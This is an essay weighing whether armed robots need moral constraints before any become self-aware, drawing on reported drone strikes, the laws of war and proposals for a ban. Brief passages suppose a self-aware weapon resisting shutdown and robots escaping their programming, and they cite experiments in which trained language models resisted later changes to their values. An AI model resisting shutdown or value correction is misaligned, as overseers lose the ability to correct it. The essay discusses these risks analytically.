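# Whether military robots need built-in moral constraints before they become self-aware

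## Armed robots today, and what autonomy and self-awareness mean

Armed forces use robots to scout, carry supplies, defuse bombs, stand guard and attack. Some armed robots already carry out parts of an attack without a person deciding each step, and in a few reported cases they have carried out nearly all of it. Nobody has shown that any of them is self-aware. Some writers argue that designers should build moral limits into these machines now, before they become self-aware. Others reply that self-awareness is remote, or that it is irrelevant because a machine with no inner life can still kill the wrong person. Whether robots need moral limits before they become self-aware depends a good deal on what "autonomous", "self-aware" and "moral" mean for a machine, and people on both sides use these words loosely.

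*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's research office, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The US Air Force's Predator aircraft counts as a robot even though it is remotely piloted, because it handles some of its own navigation. A remote-controlled toy car doesn't count, since the child makes every decision.

### Autonomy, function by function

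For Lin and colleagues, an autonomous machine is one that can operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, once someone has activated it, "at least in some areas of operation". That last qualification matters a lot. An attack is made up of several jobs, and a machine may do one of them alone and leave the rest to people. Four are enough for most purposes:

- moving to the place of the attack;
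- finding things there that might be targets;
- choosing which of them to attack;
- firing, which for a one-way drone means flying into the target and exploding.

A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others, so the question "how autonomous is this weapon?" rarely has a single answer. A drone may fly hundreds of kilometres on its own but select no targets, while a gun bolted to a ship's deck may select targets and fire on its own.

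Choosing a target is the most morally significant step in an attack, and weapons are usually classified by whether a person or the machine does it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A semi-autonomous weapon does some tasks itself, such as navigating or tracking, but attacks only targets that a person has selected. Governments' official definitions differ in ways that matter for regulation. The Turkish broadcaster Anews points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. It also notes that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

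### What forces have in the field

The early armed robots did almost nothing alone. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer (2009) describes SWORDS as the first armed robot designed to roam the battlefield. It was a small tracked vehicle with a gun mount that American forces used in Iraq. A soldier steered it by radio or fibre-optic wire, aimed through its five cameras and fired. PackBot, an unarmed bomb-disposal robot used in the same war, was more autonomous because it could drive itself and retrace its path to its starting point.

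Close-in guns on warships, a last defence against missiles, are older than either and far more autonomous. The American one, Phalanx, combines a radar with a rotary cannon. In automatic mode it detects an incoming object, calculates from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, tracks it and fires. This takes seconds, and a sailor who had to approve each shot might well do so too late. The crew decides when to turn the automatic mode on and can turn it off. Phalanx fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, though it was designed decades ago without anything like modern AI. Most people find it tolerable because it shoots at fast metal objects, usually over open sea.

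Sentry guns perform the same functions on land, where people walk. In *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, Anderson (2010) quotes the cognitive scientist Colin Allen, who says that guns in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas can target and fire without a human decision, and that they could not tell a child who strayed into the zone from an adult. Accounts of those guns have conflicted over whether a soldier has to approve each shot. More recently, the Ukrainian company DevDroid has made remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and follow people. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that these guns have no automatic firing option, because the company worries about friendly fire when Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform. "We can enable it", its representative said, once the firm has more feedback from the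 troops. The weapon is apparently semi-autonomous rather than autonomous because the manufacturer has chosen not to enable automatic firing.

Recent advances in autonomy have been mostly in drones, mainly because of jamming. A drone that depends on satellite signals and a radio link becomes useless when the enemy jams both, so engineers have moved one function after another on board. Navigation is the least controversial of these. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's long-range Geran drones can find their way by comparing the ground with stored pictures of the terrain. A Geran that does only this is autonomous in how it moves, but a person chooses its destination before launch.

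Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock for the final approach. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian agency UNIAN's summary of a Business Insider report from August 2026, describes how it works. A person finds and chooses the target, then marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The software tracks the target and corrects the drone's course. If jamming then cuts the video or the command link, the drone continues towards the target. According to the BBC, the drone flies alone for the last few hundred metres. It is a semi-autonomous weapon in the strict sense, because the machine finishes the attack after a person has decided whom or what it will hit.

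Beyond this point there is little public evidence. One example is the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine flies against Russian supply trucks. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, cites it in the UNIAN summary as an example of target lock and says it is linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, says instead that inside Russian-held territory the Hornet can independently select its target, even without a connection to the pilot. He also says that the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear. Both of Barros's statements come from Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a repost of a FRANCE 24 investigation. When FRANCE 24's reporters asked, the manufacturer would not comment on the piloting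 system and the Ukrainian army did not answer. The published videos show a red square appearing around a truck, but it would look the same whether a person or a program had put it there.

The best-documented case of a machine choosing its own target is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. One of the drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no pilot was involved. The drones, of a cheap type called Molniya, flew in a group of about six. They had cameras but no antennas, and none of them transmitted anything. Their small Nvidia computers were unencrypted, so experts could examine the stored terrain images and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. According to the experts,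 an operator sends the drone to a site such as a petrol station, and near the site the drone picks its own final target, such as a propane tank.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It does not by itself show that the drone chose a target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The claim that it chose one rests on its code, which the public knows only through Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The reporters did see and photograph Nvidia modules in two other captured drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The same article also reports, though most headlines did not, that the drone never reached the object it had picked. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall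 and exploded near people sheltering below. If the account is right, software chose the target, but the three people died because the drone flew badly.

Whether this weapon was autonomous depends on what counts as the "target". A person chose the petrol station and the drone chose the tank, so the weapon was autonomous if the target was the tank, but only semi-autonomous if it was the station. The larger the area in which the machine may choose, the less the person decides. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 said it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, but in the same answer described a drone that searches for and identifies a target alone after an operator guides it to an area. If such a drone then attacks without human approval, it already meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

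Set side by side, the systems divide the work as follows.

| System | Moving | Finding | Choosing | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWORDS | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Fixed to the ship | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| DevDroid machine gun | Person | Machine | Person | Person |
| Geran with image navigation only | Machine | Person, before launch | Person, before launch | Machine |
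| Drone with target lock | Person, then machine | Person | Person | Machine |
| Hornet | Partly machine | Reportedly machine | Accounts conflict | Machine at the end |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Machine | Reportedly machine | Person chose the site, machine reportedly the object | Machine |

The Molniya probably was not the first of its kind. According to Tom's Hardware, Russia has used another drone, the V2U, in combat since February 2025. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that captured V2Us lack the parts an operator would need to control them, and that V2Us selected targets independently in battle. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, with no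 human oversight. The journal treats this claim as unconfirmed.

These are still exceptions. Zhluktenko says that the systems now on the battlefield keep a human largely in the loop, presumably referring to the Ukrainian ones he knows. But the exceptions have multiplied quickly. As late as June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described AI drones mainly as something Russia and Ukraine were racing to develop, and the claim in its title is now out of date.

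### Intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness

Nothing above implies anything about a machine's mind. Autonomy concerns whether a person or the machine does the job. People often confuse it with three other properties, but a machine can lack any of them and still be autonomous.

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems across varied circumstances, and it comes in degrees. A buried landmine has none, but on a literal reading of the definition it is an autonomous weapon, because it "selects" whoever steps on it and attacks without anyone's approval. Software can also have some intelligence without being autonomous in this sense. The BBC reports that Ukrainian software sifts more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identifies targets and puts them on a map. This takes a fair amount of visual skill, but the software doesn't attack the targets.

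Self-awareness is a system's capacity to represent itself as a distinct thing with its own states. The investigators report that the Molniya can recognise a propane tank, but nothing they describe suggests that it represents itself. The boundary is less sharp than it looks, though, because a Geran that matches the ground against stored pictures has to work out its own position, which is one of its states. It therefore has a minimal self-representation, a pair of coordinates used for steering. People who worry about self-aware weapons have in mind a richer kind, which would let a machine represent itself as damaged, mistaken or about to be switched off, and plan accordingly.

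Consciousness means having experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in the 1970s. Anderson describes Onyx, a guided parachute for dropping supplies that steers itself to the ground by pulling on two brake lines. Nobody supposes that the descent feels like anything to Onyx. At least in principle, a system could also be self-aware without being conscious, or conscious without being self-aware. A robot might keep a detailed model of its own body and feel nothing, and a newborn baby plausibly feels pain before it has any idea of itself.

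Reporting on the Zaporizhzhia strike shows how easily the terms are confused. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays analysts' concern that such drones leave machines to interpret the laws of war. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the software to UNN in much more modest terms. He says it compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. If Hetman is right, the drone does not interpret the law, and any interpreting was done months earlier and elsewhere by the people who wrote the list of objects.

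### Agents, patients and constraints

Moral philosophers distinguish between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and who can be held responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. Most adults are both, and a landmine is neither. A baby is only a patient, because it can be wronged but can't sensibly be blamed for anything.

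Lin and colleagues define moral agency a little differently, as the ability to make moral judgments and choose one's actions accordingly, and they set aside free will, personhood and moral responsibility. This definition is easier for a machine to meet. One can imagine a program that sorts proposed attacks into permitted and forbidden and acts on the result, although it would be odd to hold that program morally responsible.

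A moral constraint is a limit built into a machine's design that stops it from acting in ways judged wrong or unlawful. DevDroid's omission of an automatic trigger works as one, even if the firm's motive was to avoid shooting its own side. The machine need not be an agent or a patient, or be aware of anything, to have such a constraint. A constraint would make a weapon unable to fire on a hospital, if it can recognize one, whereas an order not to fire binds only the operator, who may disobey it, forget it or never receive it.

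### The three rules, applied to one hilltop

Most proposals for such constraints draw on the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, and above all on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Anderson reconstructs a real decision that shows what each duty requires.

In August 2007, an American pilot at a base near Las Vegas was flying an armed Reaper drone over eastern Afghanistan when he spotted four men on a hilltop at two in the morning local time. They were American soldiers, but no friendly troops were reported on the hill, and the men were well placed to ambush an American raiding party due in a few hours. The pilot's commander, Colonel David Sullivan, ordered the ten-minute sequence for launching a missile. Then he noticed two of the men doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never known Taliban fighters to do in his years of watching their small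 units. Commanders on the ground checked with their field units one last time, one of the men picked up a portable phone, and Sullivan called off the strike with minutes to spare.

**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Sullivan had to decide who the four men were. The hour and their position suggested insurgents rather than goatherds, but the men were saved by a cue that no one would have thought to put on a list. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Strictly speaking, killing the four would have been a catastrophic mistake but not a breach of distinction, since one's own soldiers are not civilians. Recognizing either group takes the same skill, however, and Anderson's experts call all of it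 discrimination.

The law also protects fighters who surrender. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers waved bed sheets and undershirts at a Pioneer, a small drone that spotted targets for naval guns. Singer calls this the first surrender of human soldiers to an unmanned system. It could work because people were watching the drone's video. A drone whose software recognises only vehicles and soldiers would also need a way to recognise a white sheet as a sign of surrender.

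**Proportionality** applies once the target is lawful. Suppose that the last check had confirmed the four as Taliban, and that a family was asleep in a farmhouse below the hill. The rule forbids the attack only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Here the advantage is considerable, because the strike would protect a raiding party from ambush. If headquarters had cancelled the raid an hour earlier, the same strike would bring a much smaller advantage, and the same risk to the family might be excessive. So the answer depends on facts that a camera over the hill can't show. There is also no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and two conscientious commanders may disagree about a close case.

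**Precaution** is the duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians, before and during the attack. It includes verifying the target, as Sullivan did when he asked for one more check, and choosing the weapon and moment that will do civilians the least harm. On this hill, that might mean using a smaller warhead or waiting until the men had moved away from the farmhouse. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Sullivan could do this because he was still connected to the Reaper, and the people who knew where the American units were could still reach him. If a drone has no antenna, its commander can't stop the strike after launch. Only the onboard software can then respond to new facts, and only if someone has programmed it to detect them.

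## The argument for building moral constraints in early

The case for putting moral constraints into military robots now comes in two versions. The more dramatic one looks ahead to self-aware machines, and it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Military robots already act with limited independence.
2. Their independence will grow, perhaps until some of them are self-aware.
3. A self-aware armed machine without moral limits would be dangerous.
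4. Moral limits are hard to add to a machine afterwards.
5. So designers must build the limits in now.

The word "perhaps" makes this an argument from precaution. To accept it, someone only has to think that even a modest chance of self-aware weapons justifies some expense today. The argument also assumes, though the list omits it, that limits built into today's machines would still work in whichever later machine becomes self-aware.

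### Independence, self-awareness and danger

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Phalanx guns already choose their own targets, and according to the Ukrainian account, so did the Molniya drone at Zaporizhzhia. The premise requires only this practical independence, so it can hold even if, as one might object, such machines don't really act at all. *The Robots of Deon* (2026), a post on A Philosopher's Blog, illustrates the objection by comparing an armed robot that spares an unarmed person to a supermarket door, which opens for customers but isn't polite. The post also replies that a person in the robot's sights wants to know whether it will shoot, not whether it is a moral agent.

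The second premise combines two claims, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. Military robots have clearly become more independent. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no robot then in American service was fully autonomous across a wide range of conditions, and that many relied on people to fire. They expected pressure from Congress to change this, because a 2000 law had called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. But people can still fly unmanned aircraft remotely, and jamming has probably done more than any such target to make weapons autonomous.

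None of this shows that robots are becoming self-aware. A drone could get steadily better at recognising propane tanks and still represent nothing about itself except its position. A defender of the premise can reply that designers may have practical reasons to give a weapon a richer model of itself, for example to help it detect damage or an unreliable camera. That change would be gradual and deliberate rather than a side effect of autonomy, and researchers disagree about how near it is.

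As for the third premise, an armed machine without moral limits is dangerous whether or not it is self-aware, as landmines show. Self-awareness could add to the danger, because a machine that expects to be switched off could try to prevent it, even without hating anyone, if being switched off would frustrate one of its goals. But self-awareness could also make a weapon safer, since a machine that can recognize that it might be mistaken has a reason to hold its fire.

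Lin and colleagues write that robots might escape their programming by learning, by building other robots without the same limits, through malfunction or programming error, or because someone hacks them. They thought hacking was possible in the near term but expected robots that radically raise their own intelligence to be a long way off. According to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, most critics of autonomous weapons want limits so that people keep the decision to kill, not because they fear an uprising.

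The third premise also counts against the conclusion. If a self-aware machine is dangerous because it can revise its own programming, it may be able to revise its moral limits as well. Early limits would then help only if the machine's goals gave it a reason to keep them, or if they were built into something it couldn't alter, such as a separate circuit that controls the trigger.

A different worry is that a self-aware machine might also be conscious, and so a moral patient that built-in constraints could wrong. Lin and colleagues call programming that never lets a robot set its own goals "slave morality", and say any decision to lift such a restriction would need careful thought. The worry has some force for machines in general but not much for moral constraints on weapons, since nobody thinks armies wrong human soldiers by forbidding them to shoot civilians.

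### The version that needs no self-awareness

The more careful case for early constraints leaves self-awareness out. Lin and colleagues made it in their 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research. Lin summed up the report as a call for a "warrior code", according to Gizmodo's *Navy Says Combat Robots Multiplying Fast, Need “Battlefield Ethics” Pronto*. Lin and colleagues took much of their account of machine morality from *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2008), a book by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, the cognitive scientist who warned about the Korean sentry guns. Allen's case doesn't depend on a sudden leap in machine intelligence. In his essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he described himself as sceptical of the "Singularity", the moment when some technologists expect machines to overtake human intelligence.

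Wallach and Allen classify machines by their autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is what a machine has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is the range of facts it can use in deciding. In Yale Scientific's examples, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it can sense the temperature and turn on a furnace, although what it senses is of little moral interest. As machines gain more of both, they need a different kind of morality.

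A robot has **operational morality** when its designers ensure good conduct by foreseeing the situations it will face and fixing its responses in advance. Lin and colleagues say that the people who design and deploy such a robot control its actions entirely. The robot doesn't weigh consequences, work out which rule applies or rank rules that conflict. A sentry gun that can't fire outside a fenced zone has operational morality, at least as long as the fence keeps bystanders out.

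**Functional morality** is a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to morally relevant facts. It doesn't require consciousness. Wallach and Allen distinguish it from full moral agency, the far end of their scale, which they say no machine comes close to.

Lin and colleagues give three reasons why operational morality won't be enough for many robots.

The first reason is that robots are becoming more autonomous. A robot that can choose its route, target, weapon and timing faces far more combinations of choices than one with two possible actions, and its designers have to decide in advance how it should handle every one.

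The second is that robots will face situations their designers didn't anticipate, because the surroundings are complicated or because someone uses the robot for a job it wasn't built for. Wallach later gave a good example in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM). Suppose an army loads explosives onto Big Dog, a four-legged carrying robot, and sends it by satellite navigation to an enemy outpost. While the robot is walking there, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot arrives and explodes as its designers intended. A robot with functional morality would need to notice the patients, understand that they matter, and stop.

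The third reason is that the technology is too complex for engineers to predict how a robot will respond to new inputs. But this also counts against functional morality, because software that weighs moral considerations is itself complex, and engineers would find it harder to predict than a rule such as "never fire outside the fence". So although complexity is a good reason to distrust a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, it doesn't clearly support adding moral reasoning to its software.

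Armies could avoid the difficulty by keeping robots in places so simple that operational morality is enough. Lin and colleagues discuss one such proposal, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, to use combat robots only in zones of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. But armies at war don't reliably keep machines within the limits they were designed for. Wallach (2013) points out in *Terminating the Terminator* that Defense Secretary Robert Gates authorised new drones for Iraq and Afghanistan before anyone had fully tested them.

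The 2008 report's proposal is also more modest than its three reasons suggest. Since the first robots would do narrow jobs, Lin and colleagues thought it enough to start by programming in operational morality, the basic rules that apply to each job. Functional morality would follow as robots became more capable. Their goal was a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, not a morally perfect one. Even functional morality may be unachievable, however. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, notes that several philosophers are pessimistic about machine ethics, though it isn't always clear whether they doubt functional morality or only full moral agency.

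If the danger is an unforeseen situation rather than a self-aware machine, designers have only until the weapon goes into use to build in moral constraints. Phalanx, the V2U and the Molniya are already in use. Lin and colleagues describe a "first-generation problem", which is that nobody will know exactly which mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots have made them. A software company can correct its early mistakes with an update, but a weapon may kill people before anyone can correct its mistakes.

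### The Navy's 2014 grant

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research went on to fund an attempt at functional morality, awarding $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The project was titled *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, according to the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab. Matthias Scheutz, who led the project, defined moral competence roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on.

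Paul Bello, who directed the Navy office's cognitive science programme, didn't want ethics and law to lag behind technology in a military setting, where lives are at stake. Tucker, in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, quotes him as saying that Google's self-driving cars were already legal in several American states while researchers were still "playing catch-up" on the ethics and the law. He expected the research to be useful mainly in rescue work and medicine, but he wouldn't rule out robots in combat zones. Bertram Malle, another leader of the project, told Brown University (2014) that if robots deal with people and make more and more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical."

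Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer proposed a design with two stages. Every decision first goes through a very fast check using simple logic. If the check finds a moral difficulty, the robot starts slower reasoning. Bringsjord's example is a robot medic ordered to carry urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. On the way, it finds a Marine with a broken thigh bone. It has to decide whether to stop, and then whether it may cause him severe pain by applying traction, without which he could bleed to death. Bringsjord justifies the second stage by arguing that no finite set of rules written in advance can cover everything that happens in war.

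He is right about lists of cases. A reasoning system is more flexible because it can derive answers for cases nobody listed, but it can reason only about facts it has identified as relevant. Yale Scientific reports that Wallach calls this the "frames problem", the question of how a system can detect that it is in a morally significant situation. On the Afghan hilltop, a robot that classified the push-ups as "movement" would have passed the fast check and never started the slower reasoning.

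Sharkey had a more basic objection. He told Tucker that such a robot would follow its designer's idea of ethics but "won't really care", and that he would be deeply troubled if the military extended the system from helping the wounded to deciding whom to kill. Whether caring matters is a question about consciousness, but the concern about extending the system doesn't depend on the answer. People could cite software that schedules help for wounded soldiers as a reason to trust software that selects targets.

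The Navy was funding research and did not require any weapon to use the results. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had earlier designed software to block unlawful attacks. When Hyman asked about its prospects, it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use it. Arkin said that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback. So starting research early doesn't mean that weapons will have constraints early.

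### Are limits really hard to add later?

Both versions of the argument need something like the fourth premise, because there would be little reason to hurry if engineers could quickly add good limits to any weapon.

Slow procurement supports the premise. In 2026 GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that major American weapons programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. At that pace, a programme that starts in 2026 will deliver in about 2038, and engineers will have largely settled the design long before then. Early design decisions matter most for hardware, because a software update can't make a low-resolution camera show a white flag or let a commander recall a drone that has no antenna.

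But the average covers large programmes such as ships and aircraft, and the weapons that now reportedly choose their own targets are mostly cheap drones. Their builders can change a design quickly, more like the commercial firms GAO uses as a contrast, which develop products in short, repeated steps. If a Molniya lacks a part that a moral constraint needs, its makers can add the part to the next batch, so the obstacle is their willingness rather than time.

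A second difficulty is that nobody fully understands the code. Lin and colleagues say the belief that robots do only what people program them to do is outdated, because it comes from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs with millions of lines, no member knows all of the code, and its parts can interact in untested ways. A moral limit added to such a program is another part that can interact with the rest in this way. Wallach notes in Communications of the ACM that every corrected error and every new feature can change a system's behaviour enough to require another round of extensive testing, which no military can afford for systems it upgrades continually. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, he thinks adequate retesting is impossible.

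The main advantage of building in a moral constraint early is that engineers can design the rest of the system around it, for instance by routing every command to fire through a single checkpoint. They still need to retest the constraint after every upgrade, because a new feature can disturb an early constraint as well as a late one. The risk of such disturbance is therefore a weaker reason to build constraints in early than it seems.

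The third difficulty concerns systems that learn their behaviour from training rather than from written rules. Experiments have shown that a trained language model can sometimes resist later attempts to change its values. This is the best evidence for the premise in its original form, because the difficulty comes from what the machine has already learned. However, the experiments tested language models, not the target recognition software in a drone, which as far as anyone knows has no values.

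One objection is that machines don't become self-aware as they age. A Phalanx gun built in the 1980s won't be self-aware in 2040, however long the Navy keeps it. If a self-aware weapon ever exists, it will almost certainly be a new design running new software, and the limits written for its predecessors may not fit it at all. Some code does survive from one generation to the next because engineers reuse what works, but nobody can count on a rule written for a camera that detects rifles to restrain a machine that makes plans.

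The work that comes before the code can carry over to other robots. *The Robots of Deon* divides the task of constraining an armed robot into three steps. First, someone decides which values to impose, in practice the accepted laws and ethics of war. Next, someone translates them into behaviour, which means defining "civilian" or "surrender" in terms the robot's sensors can detect. Last, programmers write the code, allowing for enemies who might pretend to surrender to get close. The first step applies to any machine. The second carries over in part, since a definition of surrender and a large collection of recorded surrenders would be useful for testing very different robots. Most of the third has to be redone for each machine.

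So the fourth premise is true of hardware and probably of some trained systems, but much less true of rules. It supports starting early on standards, tests and physical safeguards, but gives much weaker support to the idea that moral code written today will protect anyone from a self-aware machine later.

Rules in code are also easy to remove. *The Robots of Deon* imagines a commander who switches off the robot's restrictions selectively, "or not so selectively". DevDroid could lift the restraint on its machine guns just as easily.

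### Early or late, with and without self-awareness

Even with a weakened fourth premise, building constraints early may look like a safe choice. Developers can build them early or late, and the future might go one of two ways.

| | Self-awareness arrives | Self-awareness doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraints early** | The machine starts with limits and people have experience in testing them, but the limits may not fit it or may not hold | Ordinary weapons make fewer unlawful attacks, but armies may trust and use them more |
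| **Constraints late** | A capable armed machine has no proven limits and may resist new ones | Weapons make more unlawful attacks until limits arrive, but distrust may keep their numbers down |

Early constraints are the better choice in both columns if one ignores the second half of each entry in the top row. They might prevent a disaster if robots become self-aware, and they still save civilians if robots don't. Decision theorists call such a choice dominant, and making it would not require estimating how likely self-aware machines are.

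Early constraints also have drawbacks that weaken this argument. One is false assurance, which means trusting a limit more than it deserves. *The Robots of Deon* lists public relations among the motives for robot ethics, since a promise that ethics will govern armed robots may calm a public raised on *Frankenstein*. Describing robots in human terms adds to the problem. Sharkey argues that this language, which the military has used, obscures the legal issues. A rule against shooting unarmed people is a safety feature, but an officer who hears that the robot "has ethics" may expect much more from it.

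Early constraints may also make autonomous killing respectable. Salon's *Killer robots are coming next* (2015) reports that when the political scientist Charli Carpenter polled a thousand Americans in 2013, 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, as did 70 percent of respondents on active military service. Tucker suggested that showing robots doing even limited "moral math" might defuse public anger and mistrust over armed unmanned vehicles. That is good only if the mistrust is unjustified. Lin and colleagues saw a related danger that defence organisations would point to the ethicists at work on a problem as a reason to go ahead without solving it. They thought this would be easy to detect, for example from how little money went into the research, but admitted that the discovery might come too late for the people harmed.

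Early constraints could lead to more wrongful attacks if they reassure an army enough that it uses its machines more often. Suppose that without constraints an army's machines carry out 100 attacks, of which 10 percent wrongly kill civilians, and that constraints cut the rate to 5 percent. Wrongful attacks fall from 10 to 5 if the number of attacks stays the same, but rise to 15 if the reassured army lets its machines carry out 300 attacks. In general, early constraints reduce the machines' wrongful attacks only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of attacks rises.

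Some of the extra 200 attacks might replace attacks by human soldiers. Suppose that soldiers would have carried out all 200 and killed civilians wrongly in 8 percent of them. Then the world without constraints has 26 wrongful attacks, 10 by machines and 16 by soldiers, and the world with constraints has 15, so early constraints again lead to fewer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Arkin expects robots to replace soldiers who behave worse, while critics expect robots to add attacks that nobody would otherwise have made. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2010) raises the possibility that robots make war more likely by sparing the lives of the side that uses them.

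Lin and colleagues reply that the same objection would count against better battlefield medicine, or anything else that reduces a country's own casualties. They are right that saving one's own soldiers isn't wrong in itself, but they don't show that the number of attacks would stay the same, and the arithmetic depends on that number.

Some evidence suggests that the legitimising effect is small in a major war. Russia has reportedly used the V2U and the Molniya to choose targets, and there is no public sign that it waited until they had moral constraints. Where armies will field such weapons anyway, constraints can only help, provided that nobody trusts the constraints too much. The legitimising effect is likely to be larger for governments that still hold back from using these weapons, because a claim that the machines can follow the laws of war would remove one of their reasons for holding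 back.

If military robots become self-aware, building constraints in early might even lead to the worst outcome. If people trust the constraints, field many robots and then find that a self-aware one can set its constraints aside, they are worse off than if they had fielded only a few robots that they distrusted. Early constraints are therefore not always the better choice, but they are when people test them, make modest claims about them and don't treat them as permission to use more robots.

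### Wallach's call for a prohibition

The table leaves out a third choice, which is never to let machines decide to kill. Wallach, whose work with Allen did much to establish the idea of moral machines, came to favour it. In February 2012 he thought of a presidential order declaring that weapons which initiate lethal force on their own violate the laws of war. He writes in an excerpt from his book *A Dangerous Master*, published in Salon, that the proposal was largely ignored.

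In January 2013, Wallach publicly proposed an international principle that machines should not make decisions that are harmful to humans. He called machines that pick targets and initiate force *mala in se*, Latin for "evil in themselves", because they lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to judge proportionality, and because they can't be held responsible for what they do.

Wallach's first ground depends partly on the state of technology. Arkin expects robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argue that sufficiently sophisticated autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. Wallach answers that such machines may never exist and that "warfare is not the place to test speculative possibilities." This puts the burden of proof on those who want to field the weapons, which is reasonable when mistakes kill people.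 But it supports waiting for proof and doesn't show that using the weapons is evil in itself. Wallach's later plan in Communications of the ACM would allow exceptions, probably including weapons that protect refugees, and people don't usually make exceptions for things that are evil in themselves. His second ground, about responsibility, is a better basis for a lasting prohibition because greater accuracy wouldn't remove that objection.

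Wallach wrote in 2013 that there was still an opportunity to set limits, but that it would disappear once many manufacturers and countries saw a short-term advantage in a robot arms race. He also predicted that some country would deploy crude autonomous drones and that others would use this to justify building better ones. If the Ukrainian account of the Molniya is right, the first half of that prediction has come true. His political worry is more plausible than the claim that limits are technically hard to add, because a government that already relies on a weapon has a strong reason to keep it. Diplomats have been discussing a treaty since 2014 without ending the arms race.

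He still supported work on moral machines, telling Tucker in 2014 that research should begin at once into how far robots can make appropriate decisions. This is compatible with a prohibition on lethal decisions, because the prohibition wouldn't affect a robot medic, which needs moral competence. A prohibition could also be implemented as the simplest kind of moral constraint, a weapon that can't fire without a person's authorisation. The person, rather than the weapon, would have to recognise a civilian or a white flag.

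Wallach concedes in Communications of the ACM that this constraint would be hard to verify. A permitted robot may differ from a forbidden one by only a switch or a few lines of code, which its owner could change the day after an inspection. He also wants the authorisation to come in real time, so that a commander can't satisfy the rule by approving an attack in advance and leaving the machine to find its victims. A Molniya that picks its own target at a petrol station would clearly break that rule. A drone on target lock is harder to classify, since a person chose the target but may no longer be able to call off the attack. Wallach expected borderline cases like this and wanted negotiators to agree on the principle before arguing about them.

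## Whether self-aware machines are near

Proponents of built-in moral constraints argue that military robots need them before they become self-aware. Critics reply that self-awareness is too remote to determine when constraints are needed, and that worrying about it draws attention to the wrong machines.

In 2009, after six months reading US Air Force plans, Noel Sharkey said the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction". He warned against mistaking progress in speech perception and face recognition for true intelligence, as Schley (2009) reports in *Danger, danger*. Sharkey was afraid of people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, a danger he thought had already arrived, and not of super-intelligent robots taking over the world.

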